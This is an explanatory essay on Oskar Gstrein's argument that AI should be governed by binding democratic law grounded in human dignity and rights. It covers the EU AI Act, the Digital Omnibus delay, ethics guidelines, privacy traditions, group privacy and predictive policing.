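# Oskar Gstrein's case for governing artificial intelligence through human rights

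## Who is Oskar Gstrein, and what does he argue?

Oskar J. Gstrein is a legal scholar at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands who writes about how societies govern data and artificial intelligence (AI). He studies how broad commitments, such as the human right to privacy, become detailed rules that companies and public offices have to follow. Much of his recent work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, which sets duties according to the risk of each use. He wants AI to be steered by binding, democratically made law that serves human dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that forbids treating them as a mere object. He presents this view across articles, essays and interviews, and readers have to combine several of these to understand parts of it, including the place of human rights law.

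### Career and work

Gstrein has a background in law and philosophy. He works at Campus Fryslân, the University of Groningen's interdisciplinary faculty in Leeuwarden, where he directs the bachelor's programme in data science and society. Corporaal (2025) reports in *How to deal with the datafication of our society?* that Gstrein asked in his doctoral research whether the "right to be forgotten" should become a more universal human right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 includes a version of this right, which lets people ask an organisation to erase data about them.

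He came to Groningen to work with the first United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, an independent expert whom the UN's Human Rights Council appointed to investigate and report on that subject. The work covered privacy, internet governance, surveillance and cybersecurity, according to an April 2024 version of his University of Groningen staff page, *O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein, Dr*. He helped organise workshops around the world, and told Corporaal that he kept noticing "a hunger to use more data" and little idea of how to do so while respecting individual rights or people in easily stigmatised groups.

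*How to protect privacy in a datafied society?* (Gstrein and Beaulieu, 2022) compares legal and conceptual ways of protecting privacy under datafication, the turning of social life, bodies and behaviour into data that people can store, trade and use for prediction. Gstrein has also often written with Zwitter, whose *List of Publications and Presentations* includes their joint papers on predictive policing, digital identity and the use of personal data against COVID-19. The two also edited a 2023 research handbook on the politics and governance of big data and AI.

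On his current University of Groningen staff page, *prof. dr. O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein*, he describes the common thread of his research as the study of how general principles turn into specific frameworks for data and technology. He lists human rights among these principles, alongside ethical and policy principles. A scholar can study how principles become rules without putting one kind first, so the research programme alone does not show what he thinks AI law should be based on.

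In March 2026, Gstrein was Associate Professor "Human Dignity in the Digital Age" at the University of Groningen. He wrote on his university profile page, *O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein, Dr*, that he devoted his academic work and passion to that theme. By September he held a chair in Data Governance and Digital Autonomy, and the page no longer included that sentence. Digital autonomy is roughly the ability of people, institutions and states to run their digital affairs without depending on a few large technology companies.

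This probably does not reflect a change of heart. The new title came with his appointment as adjunct professor, and in the University of Groningen's *Two new adjunct professors strengthen Campus Fryslân’s interdisciplinary profile* (2026), he called the post a chance to "deepen and expand" his existing work. He was already coordinating a "data autonomy" theme in April 2024, when dignity was still his overall heading, so the interest is older than the title. The new page still mentions human rights. The one small sign of drift is that he described himself in March as studying how "the human right to privacy" translates into the GDPR, and in September as studying how "privacy" does. This is weak evidence of anything more than a change in how he presents himself.

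### What makes a human right binding

A human right becomes legally binding on a state once the state accepts it, usually by ratifying a treaty or writing the right into its constitution. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is not a treaty, but a 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, turned many of its promises, including privacy and non-discrimination, into duties for the states that joined. A state owes these duties to the people who hold the rights. Its officials must not violate those rights, and it must also protect people from violations by others.

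Protection from others matters a great deal for AI because private companies build most of it. Human rights treaties generally do not bind companies directly, so the state has to pass a law that does. If it fails to, an injured person's complaint at the international level is against the state. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights found against the Dutch state because a gap in its criminal law had left a disabled sixteen-year-old without protection from a private attacker. How well human rights protect people from a software firm therefore depends heavily on the quality of the legislation. Gstrein studies how human rights are applied to companies through such laws. He and Beaulieu begin their survey of privacy with legal approaches because these have a "formally binding nature", and they trace the authority of such law to a long history of political struggle.

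Of the three organisations that matter here, the United Nations has the widest membership, and more than 170 states have joined the 1966 covenant. The UN's enforcement is weak because its expert committees can review what states do and hear some complaints, but cannot compel a government to comply. In *Human Rights & Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum, Carli and Tang (2025) also count the Special Rapporteurs and the High Commissioner for Human Rights among the UN's means of protection. General Assembly resolutions, such as the March 2024 resolution on AI that the Global Campus of Human Rights cites, are recommendations.

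The Council of Europe is smaller and has a court. It is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone who has exhausted the national courts can take a member state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the state has a legal duty to comply with the judgment. In 2024 the organisation also adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. (The similarly named Council of the European Union is a different thing, the body in which EU governments vote on EU laws.)

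The European Union has 27 members and, unlike the other two, can pass regulations that apply directly to companies in all of them. EU law calls human rights "fundamental rights" and sets most of them out in a Charter, which binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. But the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights. Each law needs a basis in the founding treaties, and the main one for the AI Act is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market. A second basis, Article 16, concerns personal data. These limits on the EU's powers partly explain why its AI law resembles law for consumer goods.

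### Three ways to govern a hiring program

A program that ranks job applicants might place women lower because it learned from an employer's past decisions. This is an ordinary case. Gstrein and Beaulieu mention in passing that hiring algorithms are spreading, alongside the example of LinkedIn, which has learned to treat a new profile photograph as a sign that someone is looking for work.

AI ethics principles are non-binding guidance for the developers and users of AI. Gstrein (2022), in *European AI Regulation*, lists the seven requirements that an EU expert group proposed: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. A developer who followed them when building a system to rank job applicants would test the ranking for bias against women,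 tell applicants how it works and leave a recruiter in charge of the decision. However, the guidelines set no penalty for developers who ignore them, and a rejected applicant could not sue under them.

Product regulation lets firms sell goods across a market once the goods meet common safety standards. The AI Act mostly works this way, with requirements that depend on the risk category. It bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses carry most of the Act's duties, limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, and low- or minimal-risk uses carry no specific duties. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, is hard to place in any category because it has no single purpose. The Act gives it a separate chapter.

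Employment is on the high-risk list, so the maker of the ranking program must manage its risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Public authorities monitor the market and can impose fines. The rejected applicant has a limited role. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, and in some cases Article 86 entitles her to an explanation from the employer.

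Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to December 2027, according to *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025). A Verfassungsblog contributor described the change as already made in September 2026, so a firm selling hiring software probably does not have to meet these duties yet.

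Human rights law starts from the job applicant's rights to privacy and freedom from discrimination. The state must protect both through legislation and give her access to a court. The EU already has much of this legislation. Equal-treatment law forbids an employer to use a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a disadvantage without good justification, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. If the employer is a public body, human rights law binds it directly. If the national courts fail her, she can bring a case against the state at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But she must first suspect the program, then gather evidence about software she has never seen, and a judgment may come years after someone else got the job. The product rules, by contrast, apply before anyone uses the program.

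Gstrein and his co-authors call the AI Act a "hybrid regulation," mostly product regulation with some protection of fundamental rights.

### His position, and what he leaves unsaid

Gstrein argues that binding public law should steer AI, because voluntary principles and market forces leave too much to a few companies. In his view, that law should aim at human dignity and the general welfare, and draw its authority from a democratic and constitutional process. It should protect groups as well as individuals, and it need not be the same everywhere.

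Most of this is explicit. In the 2024 article, Gstrein and colleagues write that AI has become "too important to only have it steered by a few powerful players", and describe the EU's answer as binding rules "which go beyond ethical principles". The 2022 article closes with the hope that AI will develop "in a way that promotes human dignity and broad societal welfare". In *The EU AI Act*, an essay against the Digital Omnibus, Gstrein (2026) asks the EU's legislators for a political narrative based on "democratic representation and constitutional principles". He made the point about groups to Corporaal, citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated systems discriminated against families, and arguing that data protection centres too much on the individual. The last claim partly rests on a small inference, because he and Beaulieu were writing about privacy, not AI law, when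 they rejected the search for "one single solution that works worldwide".

He does not oppose product regulation as such. In the 2026 essay he says that a hybrid law, while imperfect, could have been an acceptable and pragmatic choice, since the EU regulates markets well.

Gstrein does not write in any of these three pieces on the AI Act that international human rights law should anchor AI governance. Given his years of work for a UN rapporteur, he could have made that claim, as other scholars do. Beduschi (2020), in *Human Rights and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts international human rights law at the centre and wants the United Nations to lead. Lane, a colleague of Gstrein's at Groningen, observes in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that support for this kind of approach has grown among academics and practitioners.

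Gstrein comes closest to making this case in a 2022 article. He recalls that many had expected a "human-rights-focused strategy" from the Commission, and asks whether the EU had made human dignity and human rights a lower priority in favour of standard-setting and political influence. The question makes little sense unless he thinks they should be a high priority, but the expectation he reports is other people's, and he declines to answer yes or no. In the same article he calls the EU the only actor with both the weight and the will to regulate AI comprehensively, and he mentions human rights as part of its constitutional system, alongside democracy and the rule of law. By 2026 he uses the terms "constitutional", "democratic" and "fundamental rights", and does not mention international human rights law by name.

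Inside the EU the difference is small. The Charter is part of the EU's constitutional order and every member state has joined the European Convention, so a law faithful to those constitutional principles has to respect human rights. Elsewhere the difference could matter a lot. Democratic legitimacy comes from a particular public, which may vote for facial recognition in every railway station, while a human rights treaty limits what any majority can authorise. A treaty also binds an unelected government if its state has ratified it, whereas an appeal to democratic constitutionalism carries little weight with such a government.

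On the reading that best fits his texts, Gstrein judges AI law by human rights and dignity, and thinks it gets its authority from democratic, constitutional law-making. He comes close to stating the first view outright, and he does state the second for Europe. His writing gives only weak support to the stronger claim that human rights treaties should be the foundation of AI governance worldwide.

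## Why does he find ethics principles and market rules insufficient?

Gstrein values ethics principles as preparation for law, but thinks they cannot bind powerful companies. Product regulation does bind them, and he does not reject it, but he thinks a law for trading goods leaves too little room for rights and public debate.

### Ethics guidelines as groundwork

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, and the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the following year. The group derived four principles from the EU's fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system reaches its results). It turned these principles into seven more practical requirements, from human oversight to accountability. It then wrote an assessment list so that developers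 could check their own systems.

In his 2022 article, Gstrein considers the guidelines probably the group's most influential work, at least in the public's eyes. He also says the group's documents still influence debates about biased decisions, unexplained decisions and systems that oversimplify social problems. By 2026 he was calling this work the "carefully prepared groundwork" for an AI law.

The description is fair, since most of the seven requirements reappear in the AI Act as duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. Non-discrimination appears mainly as a duty to check data for bias, and accountability as a duty to keep documentation and records. Only societal and environmental well-being has no real counterpart among those duties.

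The 2024 article gives an example of what he thinks law adds. The Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images or sound to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Gstrein and colleagues expect malicious users to get around this, for instance by altering open-source models or using systems outside the EU's reach. They still think the rule is worth having, because it makes an unmarked deepfake a legal violation as well as an ethical one, so a regulator can act on it.

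He still sees a role for ethics within a legal framework. His publication list at the University of Groningen includes *Core Values for Ethical AI*, a systematic review of ethical frameworks and their applications. The 2024 article expresses the hope that, with guidance from the Commission, developers will build ethical principles into general-purpose models from the start.

Other critics are harsher about ethics principles, partly because they find them vague. Jobin and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, coded 84 ethics documents and found eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, but no principle appeared in all of them. Dignity, the value Gstrein cares most about, came ninth of the eleven. Even documents that used the same word differed a lot in what they meant by it and what they recommended.

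The other charge is that the principles change little. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites Mittelstadt's 2019 finding of little evidence that ethics frameworks had improved the design of AI systems. It also cites surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to focus on performance and innovation. The lack of evidence in 2019 is weak proof, since many of the frameworks were only a year or two old. The surveys are more persuasive because they suggest a reason: the principles give little support to a developer who wants another month to test for bias when a manager wants to release the product.

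Defenders of ethics reply that law always leaves gaps. In *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, about a Dutch tool for discussing data projects in local government, Franzke (2021) observes that some legal data practices may still be morally unacceptable and that the law does not cover every issue such a project raises. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term "soft ethics" for the study of what people ought to do beyond existing norms, including where regulation offers no guidance. Law is also slow. No part of the AI Act applied before February 2025, so for almost six years the guidelines were the EU's main guidance written specifically for AI.

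But a list of values may not help much with a hard case. In *Ethics of AI*, a chapter for a handbook on AI law and policy, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven say such lists are a good starting point but often not enough, because ethical problems depend so heavily on context.

The defenders are right about the gaps, but this does not count against Gstrein, because he wants both ethics and law. The vagueness charge is also weaker than it looks, since legal terms can be just as vague. Gstrein complained in 2022 that parts of the draft AI Act were so general that the EU's Court of Justice might need years of case law to clarify them. The advantage of law is that a court can settle what the terms mean, and companies have to accept its ruling.

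### Article 114 and the Brussels effect

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act relied on both Article 114, the single-market provision, and Article 16, on personal data, but Gstrein argued in 2022 that it clearly emphasised harmonisation, risk management and transparency. Two of the draft's four stated objectives concerned safety and fundamental rights, and the other two concerned investment and the single market.

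Gstrein did not give a plain yes or no on whether the EU had demoted dignity and human rights, because legislators were still rewriting the draft law and it drew on many legal traditions, "potentially too many" in his view. These were product standards, bans inspired by human rights, and "regulatory sandboxes" in which firms can try out risky systems under supervision.

A law based on Article 114, a market provision, can still do a lot for rights if its content is good. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, the forerunner of the GDPR, rested on an earlier version of the same provision, and it protected privacy seriously. It is more useful to ask what the law requires and who decides whether a company has complied.

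The article's title sets dignity against the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to regulate global markets on its own. As Gstrein explains it, the effect depends on five things:

- a large market;
- the capacity to regulate it;
- strict standards;
- targets that cannot easily move away, such as consumers;
- products that are cheaper to make in one version than in several.

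A global company then builds everything to the European standard, even if it is the most expensive, because running one product is simpler. Gstrein's main example of European influence is data protection. By 2022, 157 countries had data privacy laws, and most followed the European model.

Gstrein does not explain why this should conflict with dignity. One plausible reason is that legislators who want their rules to spread through trade will favour requirements that a company can meet once for a product it sells everywhere. A company can use the same technical file in many countries, whereas a right to challenge a decision needs a court or regulator in each one.

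Gstrein has become less confident that the EU's AI Act will have a "Brussels effect". In 2022 he expected the Act to have less influence than the GDPR but to be a global starting point. In 2024 he and his co-authors still saw "significant potential" for a global benchmark, but warned that data protection law had developed over decades before the GDPR, while AI was changing quickly and Europe had less influence in the field than the United States or China. By 2026 Gstrein wrote that the EU's indecision allowed those two countries to shape the field. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considers another way the Act could have influence, "experimentalist governance", in which different authorities try out rules and revise them as they learn from one another.

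### Technical standards and questions of rights

The AI Act follows the method the EU uses to regulate lifts and toys. Legislators write broad requirements, and the Commission asks private European standards organisations to work out the technical detail. If a company follows the resulting standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirement. For most high-risk uses, including hiring software, the company checks its own compliance.

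A standards committee is well suited to deciding how much weight a lift cable should hold. Deciding how to examine a hiring program for bias is harder. The committee could compare the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist, or the shares of qualified men and women whom the program wrongly rejects, and a program can pass one test but fail the other. The committee also has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, and it cannot settle that question about discrimination through engineering.

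Gstrein takes this objection from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. They argue that the method puts too much trust in AI providers and leaves decisions about rights and public values to technical experts without a democratic mandate. They want the communities that a system affects to have a real say in the standards. Gstrein calls the criticism understandable, given the attention on the riskiest uses, but he also reports the Commission's answer that most AI providers will face only light duties or none. That answer is weak, because the number of low-risk systems has no bearing on who should define fairness in a high-risk use such as hiring.

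A better defence is that elected legislators could never write and update thousands of technical tests, and that following a standard does not exempt an employer from equal-treatment law, so a rejected applicant can still sue. The Court of Justice also held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. The objection therefore supports a fairly modest reform, in which legislators would choose the fairness test and the tolerable gap after hearing from those affected, and the committees would work out how to measure that gap.

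### The case for product rules, and three doubts

Product regulation applies before anyone gets hurt, and it draws on legal powers and authorities that the EU already has. Gstrein added in 2026 that using familiar tools such as standards might also be a way to resist treating AI as exceptional.

The case is strongest for systems with one purpose because regulators can then assess the risks of that use, as Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, points out in *The European Union AI Act* (2024). A program that ranks job applicants fits this model well, but a chatbot that writes code, gives medical information and drafts legal letters does not.

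Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. It requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, adopt a copyright policy, and supply documentation to companies that build on their models and, on request, to the authorities. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* presents the addition as proof that the EU can adapt its law to a technological shift, but leaves open whether it adapted enough.

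Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter were also fairly positive about the Act in 2024. They described it as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, meaning that legislators with a democratic mandate set definitions and binding limits in advance, instead of letting industry define the field and responding later. They did not object to the Act's market basis or hybrid form as such, but they had three doubts.

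The first concern was enforcement. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act. Under a similar arrangement for the GDPR, the Irish authority drew heavy criticism for its caution towards American technology companies with European subsidiaries in Ireland. For general-purpose models, the Commission and its new AI Office enforce the Act, which avoids this problem but requires enough expert staff.

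They also worried about democratic legitimacy, because negotiators settled the final compromise in a 36-hour session and the Act leaves much of the detail to officials. As a warning, they cited the EU's phase-out of conventional light bulbs between 2009 and 2013. Legislators had passed a broad directive and the Commission worked out what it meant. There was a considerable backlash when people learned that "the Commission" was taking away their light bulbs. As a safeguard, the Act lets Parliament and the Council revoke the powers they have delegated.

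Gstrein's concern with legitimacy goes beyond parliamentary procedure. In a 2025 interview with the University of Groningen about DECIDE, a Dutch research project on AI, he said a guiding concern should be that "we do not simply impose new technologies like AI onto society". He also said researchers should ask citizens whether current systems create value for them.

The three authors doubted most whether the Act would last. This concern conflicts with the worry about legitimacy, as the definition of AI shows. The 2021 draft relied on an annex that the Commission could update fairly easily. The final Act puts the definition in its main text, which the authors consider more democratic but less future-proof, because changing it requires a full legislative procedure. They acknowledge the trade-off in this case but offer no general rule for how much officials should be able to change, which is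 a significant omission given how fast the technology moves.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The most important proposal in the Digital Omnibus was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. This could work only if legislators adopted the package before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* notes. The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for standalone systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

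In his March 2026 essay, Gstrein criticizes this proposal. He accepts that cutting purely administrative work saves businesses money, but denies that weaker safeguards lead directly to innovation. He thinks Europe's real problem is a lack of investment and infrastructure. He also objects to how the Commission collected stakeholders' complaints in workshops and turned them into technical amendments that even specialists found hard to follow. As a result, he argues, the Act lost its "plot", meaning a clear account of what the law is for and whom it serves.

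The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), and the high-risk deadlines moved, most likely to December 2027 and August 2028, the latest dates in the proposal. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers of those models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

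Gstrein thought finishing the Omnibus within a few weeks of his essay would take a "legislative miracle". It took about three months, still in time for the August deadline. The vote removed much of the uncertainty about dates he had complained about, but it does not address his criticism that the amendments lack a vision.

The best argument for the delay is that the standards were late. Without them, a small company would have to guess what an adequate bias test looks like, while a large one could pay lawyers to build a defence. Regulators would struggle to enforce such imprecise duties. On this view, starting later could protect people better than starting on time, provided the standards do arrive. The delay means about sixteen months without the high-risk duties, although data protection and equal-treatment law still apply.

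Some supporters of simplification wanted far more. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the AI Act until its drawbacks were clearer. Bieker and Nolan (2026), in a Verfassungsblog essay that Gstrein cites, object that Draghi meant the drawbacks of the regulation, not the harms of high-risk AI. In the Frankfurt School position paper *Reform der Regulierung für Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und digitale Souveränität*, Koch and Weck (2026) welcome the aim of simpler rules but consider step-by-step amendments inadequate and ask for a conceptual rethink. The September contributor to Verfassungsblog, who thinks the Act over-regulates, calls the adopted changes more cosmetic than real.

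Critics on the other side also object. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, calls the process a means of deregulation that reopened important safeguards before they had begun to apply. The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society group, suggests that the Omnibus may have made the rules more complicated.

People who want less regulation and people who want more both find the Omnibus piecemeal, which supports Gstrein's diagnosis. It supports his remedy less, because the two camps disagree about what the Act is for. A political narrative based on constitutional principles would have to persuade the people who think the Act already requires too much, and he says little in his essay about how to do that.

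### The most capable models

The 2024 article divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, following a classification by the policy researchers Maham and Küspert. Unreliable systems can discriminate, misinform or invade privacy. Criminals can misuse AI for cyberattacks and fraud. And because a few wealthy companies drive the technology, it can concentrate power and make opinion more uniform.

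The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total calculation. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Gstrein and colleagues find the criteria vague in some places and "overly precise" in others. To them, legislators seem to have stopped considering the technical details at some point and simply given officials the means to investigate the largest models.

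None of his three texts on the AI Act discusses the danger that a very capable system might escape its developers' control, though one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) lists problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the systemic risks. The 2026 essay mentions human control only in connection with autonomous weapons. His case for binding law rests on discrimination, misuse and concentrated power, so it does not depend on whether loss of control is likely. But readers who consider loss of control the main danger will find little in these texts about which rules would prevent it.

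## What do dignity, privacy and non-discrimination require of AI?

Gstrein has developed his view of privacy in the most detail. His writing on discrimination is less detailed, and he barely defines dignity, although for years he used it as the heading for his work.

### Dignity and the 1983 census judgment

Gstrein comes closest to defining dignity in a single sentence about privacy, written with Beaulieu. Drawing on Floridi, they suggest that dignity "might be understood" as the ability to exist legitimately as a human being "with twists and turns", and to create shared spaces for discretion with partners and groups. In other words, people should be free to change, be inconsistent and keep some things among friends. They do not turn this into a test that a regulator could apply to an AI system.

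Gstrein's work on policing is a better guide to what he means by dignity. Gstrein, Bunnik and Zwitter (2019), in *Ethical, Legal and Social Challenges of Predictive Policing*, write that public administration in the EU aims to promote dignity "as detailed further through individual fundamental rights and freedoms". On this view, rights define what dignity means in practice.

A German case shows how that can work. In 1983 West Germany was preparing a census under a law that parliament had adopted unanimously, as Rouvroy and Poullet (2009) note in *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*. Opponents challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The constitution contained no right to data protection, so the judges combined the inviolability of human dignity in Article 1 with the free development of one's personality in Article 2.

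The Bundesverfassungsgericht's English summary, *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*, argues that people who cannot tell what others know about them may no longer feel free to decide how to act. Someone who expects the state to record who attends a political meeting might stay at home. Free development of the personality therefore requires protection against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of personal data. The judges called the right to this protection "informational self-determination".

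According to the headnotes of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, on the basis of a clear and constitutional statute. In the German text, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 15. Dezember 1983* (1983), the judges found the census questions compatible with dignity but held that the census needed better procedural safeguards. They struck down the rules that let officials pass the answers to other authorities, for instance to check local population registers.

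Gstrein and Beaulieu think this right could spread beyond Germany, because the EU Charter protects dignity in almost the same words. They also read two German decisions from 2019 as arguably extending it to technology companies. The judgment that established the right fits less well with Gstrein's emphasis on democratic law-making, since unelected judges overruled a unanimous parliament.

### Is dignity too vague?

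In *Digital Dignity*, Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024) call dignity a "shibboleth", an idea with great moral force but no clear content, and say it may have limited effect in court. The AI Act has not made the idea much clearer. In *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Teo (2025) finds dignity's role in the law "unclear and inconsistent".

Dignity can support opposite answers to the same question. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica paid Facebook users a dollar or two to take a personality quiz, and through them harvested the data of up to 87 million people. De Hingh, in *Some Reflections on Dignity as an Alternative Legal Concept*, distinguishes two objections to this. If dignity means empowerment, the problem was inadequate consent, which better information and real choices would fix. If dignity is a constraint, the view De Hingh prefers, people's data should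 not be for sale even when they agree.

Gstrein has not clearly chosen between them. He and Beaulieu link consent to autonomy and dignity, which is the language of empowerment, but they also doubt that consent works in practice. He told Corporaal that he wants to promote dignity "on both individual and societal levels", and dignity at the societal level is hard to protect through individual choices.

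The census judgment partly answers the critics. The judges used dignity to justify a more precise right, set conditions for restricting that right, and applied them. Dignity can serve this purpose even if it is too vague for a regulator to use in deciding whether a hiring program is acceptable. But the vagueness still weakens Gstrein's 2022 article, because nobody can say whether the EU has given dignity a lower priority without first saying which rights dignity requires.

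### Privacy in a datafied society

Gstrein and Beaulieu describe datafication as a practice with four layers, using a model that Beaulieu developed with Sabina Leonelli:

- the people and institutions that work with data;
- the care they give it, which includes interpreting and maintaining it and the laws on its use;
- the capacities they need, such as skills, storage and statistical methods;
- the data themselves.

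Messaging apps show why all four matter. When a user shares an address book with WhatsApp, the company also receives the phone numbers of people who never joined, and can infer that they exist and perhaps what they are like. The terms of service cover only the user who accepted them, so a rule about consent does not protect the others. The authors conclude that regulating one technology or one sector will not be enough.

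They then compare several legal traditions, each with its own idea of what privacy is for.

| Tradition | Basic idea | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US Fourth Amendment | The state may not search people's private space without good reason | Much revealing data now sits with companies, outside the home |
| US notice and choice | Companies explain what they do with data, and customers decide | Notices are long, and refusal can mean losing access to essential services |
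| European data protection | Nobody may use personal data without a legal basis | It concentrates on individuals and needs well-funded authorities |
| Latin American habeas data | People can obtain the data that authorities hold about them | Its scope differs between countries, and enforcement is costly |
| German informational self-determination | People decide which information about themselves to share | Critics consider it utopian and hard to enforce |

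The United States and Europe differ most sharply in their default rule for data. American businesses can generally share and use data unless a specific rule forbids it, whereas in Europe nobody can do so without a legal reason.

Gstrein also criticizes the European approach for requiring a fixed purpose for each set of data, so that an interviewer who records a conversation for an article cannot later turn it into a podcast. He told Corporaal that this requirement is in tension with political and economic pressure to reuse data, for example to train AI. But he and Beaulieu also value fixed purposes because they help courts judge whether a use is legitimate and proportionate. He has not said how much reuse he would allow.

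Two newer approaches address parts of the problem. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistical results, so that an analyst can see trends but learns little about any one person. Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know things that a shop should not. Gstrein and Beaulieu worry that powerful companies could shape those norms, and they point out that differential privacy still leaves insights about whole groups fully available.

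### The problem of groups

Their most important finding is that an organisation can combine data about many people, find a pattern and apply it to someone who contributed no data. If software marks a neighbourhood as risky, for example, a resident may have no personal data to correct or erase and no individual decision to challenge.

Gstrein wants binding law that protects dignity through fundamental rights. But individuals hold most of those rights, and he thinks individual rights miss some of the worst harms of AI. To address those harms, he would have to change the rights or supplement them with other law.

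Gstrein discusses group privacy more than any other change. Groups affected by data would organise themselves and gain a say in how others use it. A town or a recognised minority could conceivably do this, but software can also create a group out of age, location and browsing habits, and its members may never learn that it exists. Gstrein and Beaulieu do not know who should speak for such people, or how decisions would take their rights into account. They mention review boards, audits and appeal procedures as early models.

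They end by suggesting that group privacy may be most useful in social science and in ethical frameworks. This conclusion is awkward for Gstrein, who thinks non-binding ethics cannot restrain powerful companies. In 2019, he and his colleagues had made the bolder suggestion that communities under increased police scrutiny could have a right to review the software and the practices based on it.

The gap is probably smaller than he implies, because organisations can sometimes enforce individual rights on behalf of many people. In 2020 civil society organisations won a case in The Hague against SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked databases to find possible welfare fraud and that officials had used in poor neighbourhoods. The court stopped the system, relying on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch data protection authority also acted on the childcare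 benefits scandal, though only years after families had been harmed, when it fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, partly for discriminatory use of nationality data.

Product regulation can also help, because a duty to check training data for bias protects everyone the software might sort, including people who do not know it has put them in a group. Gstrein does not make this argument, but it gives him a good reason to value the product side of the AI Act.

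### Non-discrimination and predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crime is likely, or who might be involved. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System divides the map into squares of, for example, 125 by 125 metres and highlights those with a higher risk. In the German state of Lower Saxony, the PreMap tool scores the area within 400 metres of a burglary for 72 hours, because burglars often strike again nearby.

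Police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. If a force has patrolled one neighbourhood heavily for years, software that forecasts crime from these records will rate it as risky, and more officers will go there and record more offences. The new records then seem to confirm the forecast. Gstrein and colleagues call one result "evidence-based stigma", in which data reinforce existing prejudice against an area and its residents.

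They do not want to ban predictive policing. They think it could help police forces understand their own work, and point out that human decisions can be opaque too. But they found no convincing evidence that it reduces crime. In an Amsterdam pilot, the Dutch system predicted about 30% of burglaries, but this does not show that it prevented any. A study in Baden-Württemberg found a moderate effect at best.

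Gstrein's treatment of non-discrimination is much less developed than his work on privacy. The 2019 article explains how biased data can harm people, but its legal section covers privacy and data protection and leaves out equality law. He offers no test for when a difference between groups becomes unlawful discrimination.

The omission matters because equality law already compares groups. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about six metres up, out of easy reach, in a mostly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a non-Roma shopkeeper could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage. A neighbourhood that police software has marked as risky is in a similar position, although the directive in that case does not clearly cover policing.

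The final AI Act bans software that predicts a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, such as those the Dutch map and PreMap produce. Gatti, in *'Crime before it happens'*, criticises the Act for making so much depend on whether a forecast resembles profiling. Gatti also argues that a right to human review suits a court decision better than a forecast that only police officers see.

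### Face recognition for exceptional cases

The 2021 draft of the AI Act banned live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. In his 2022 article, Gstrein argued that these exceptions could undermine the ban.

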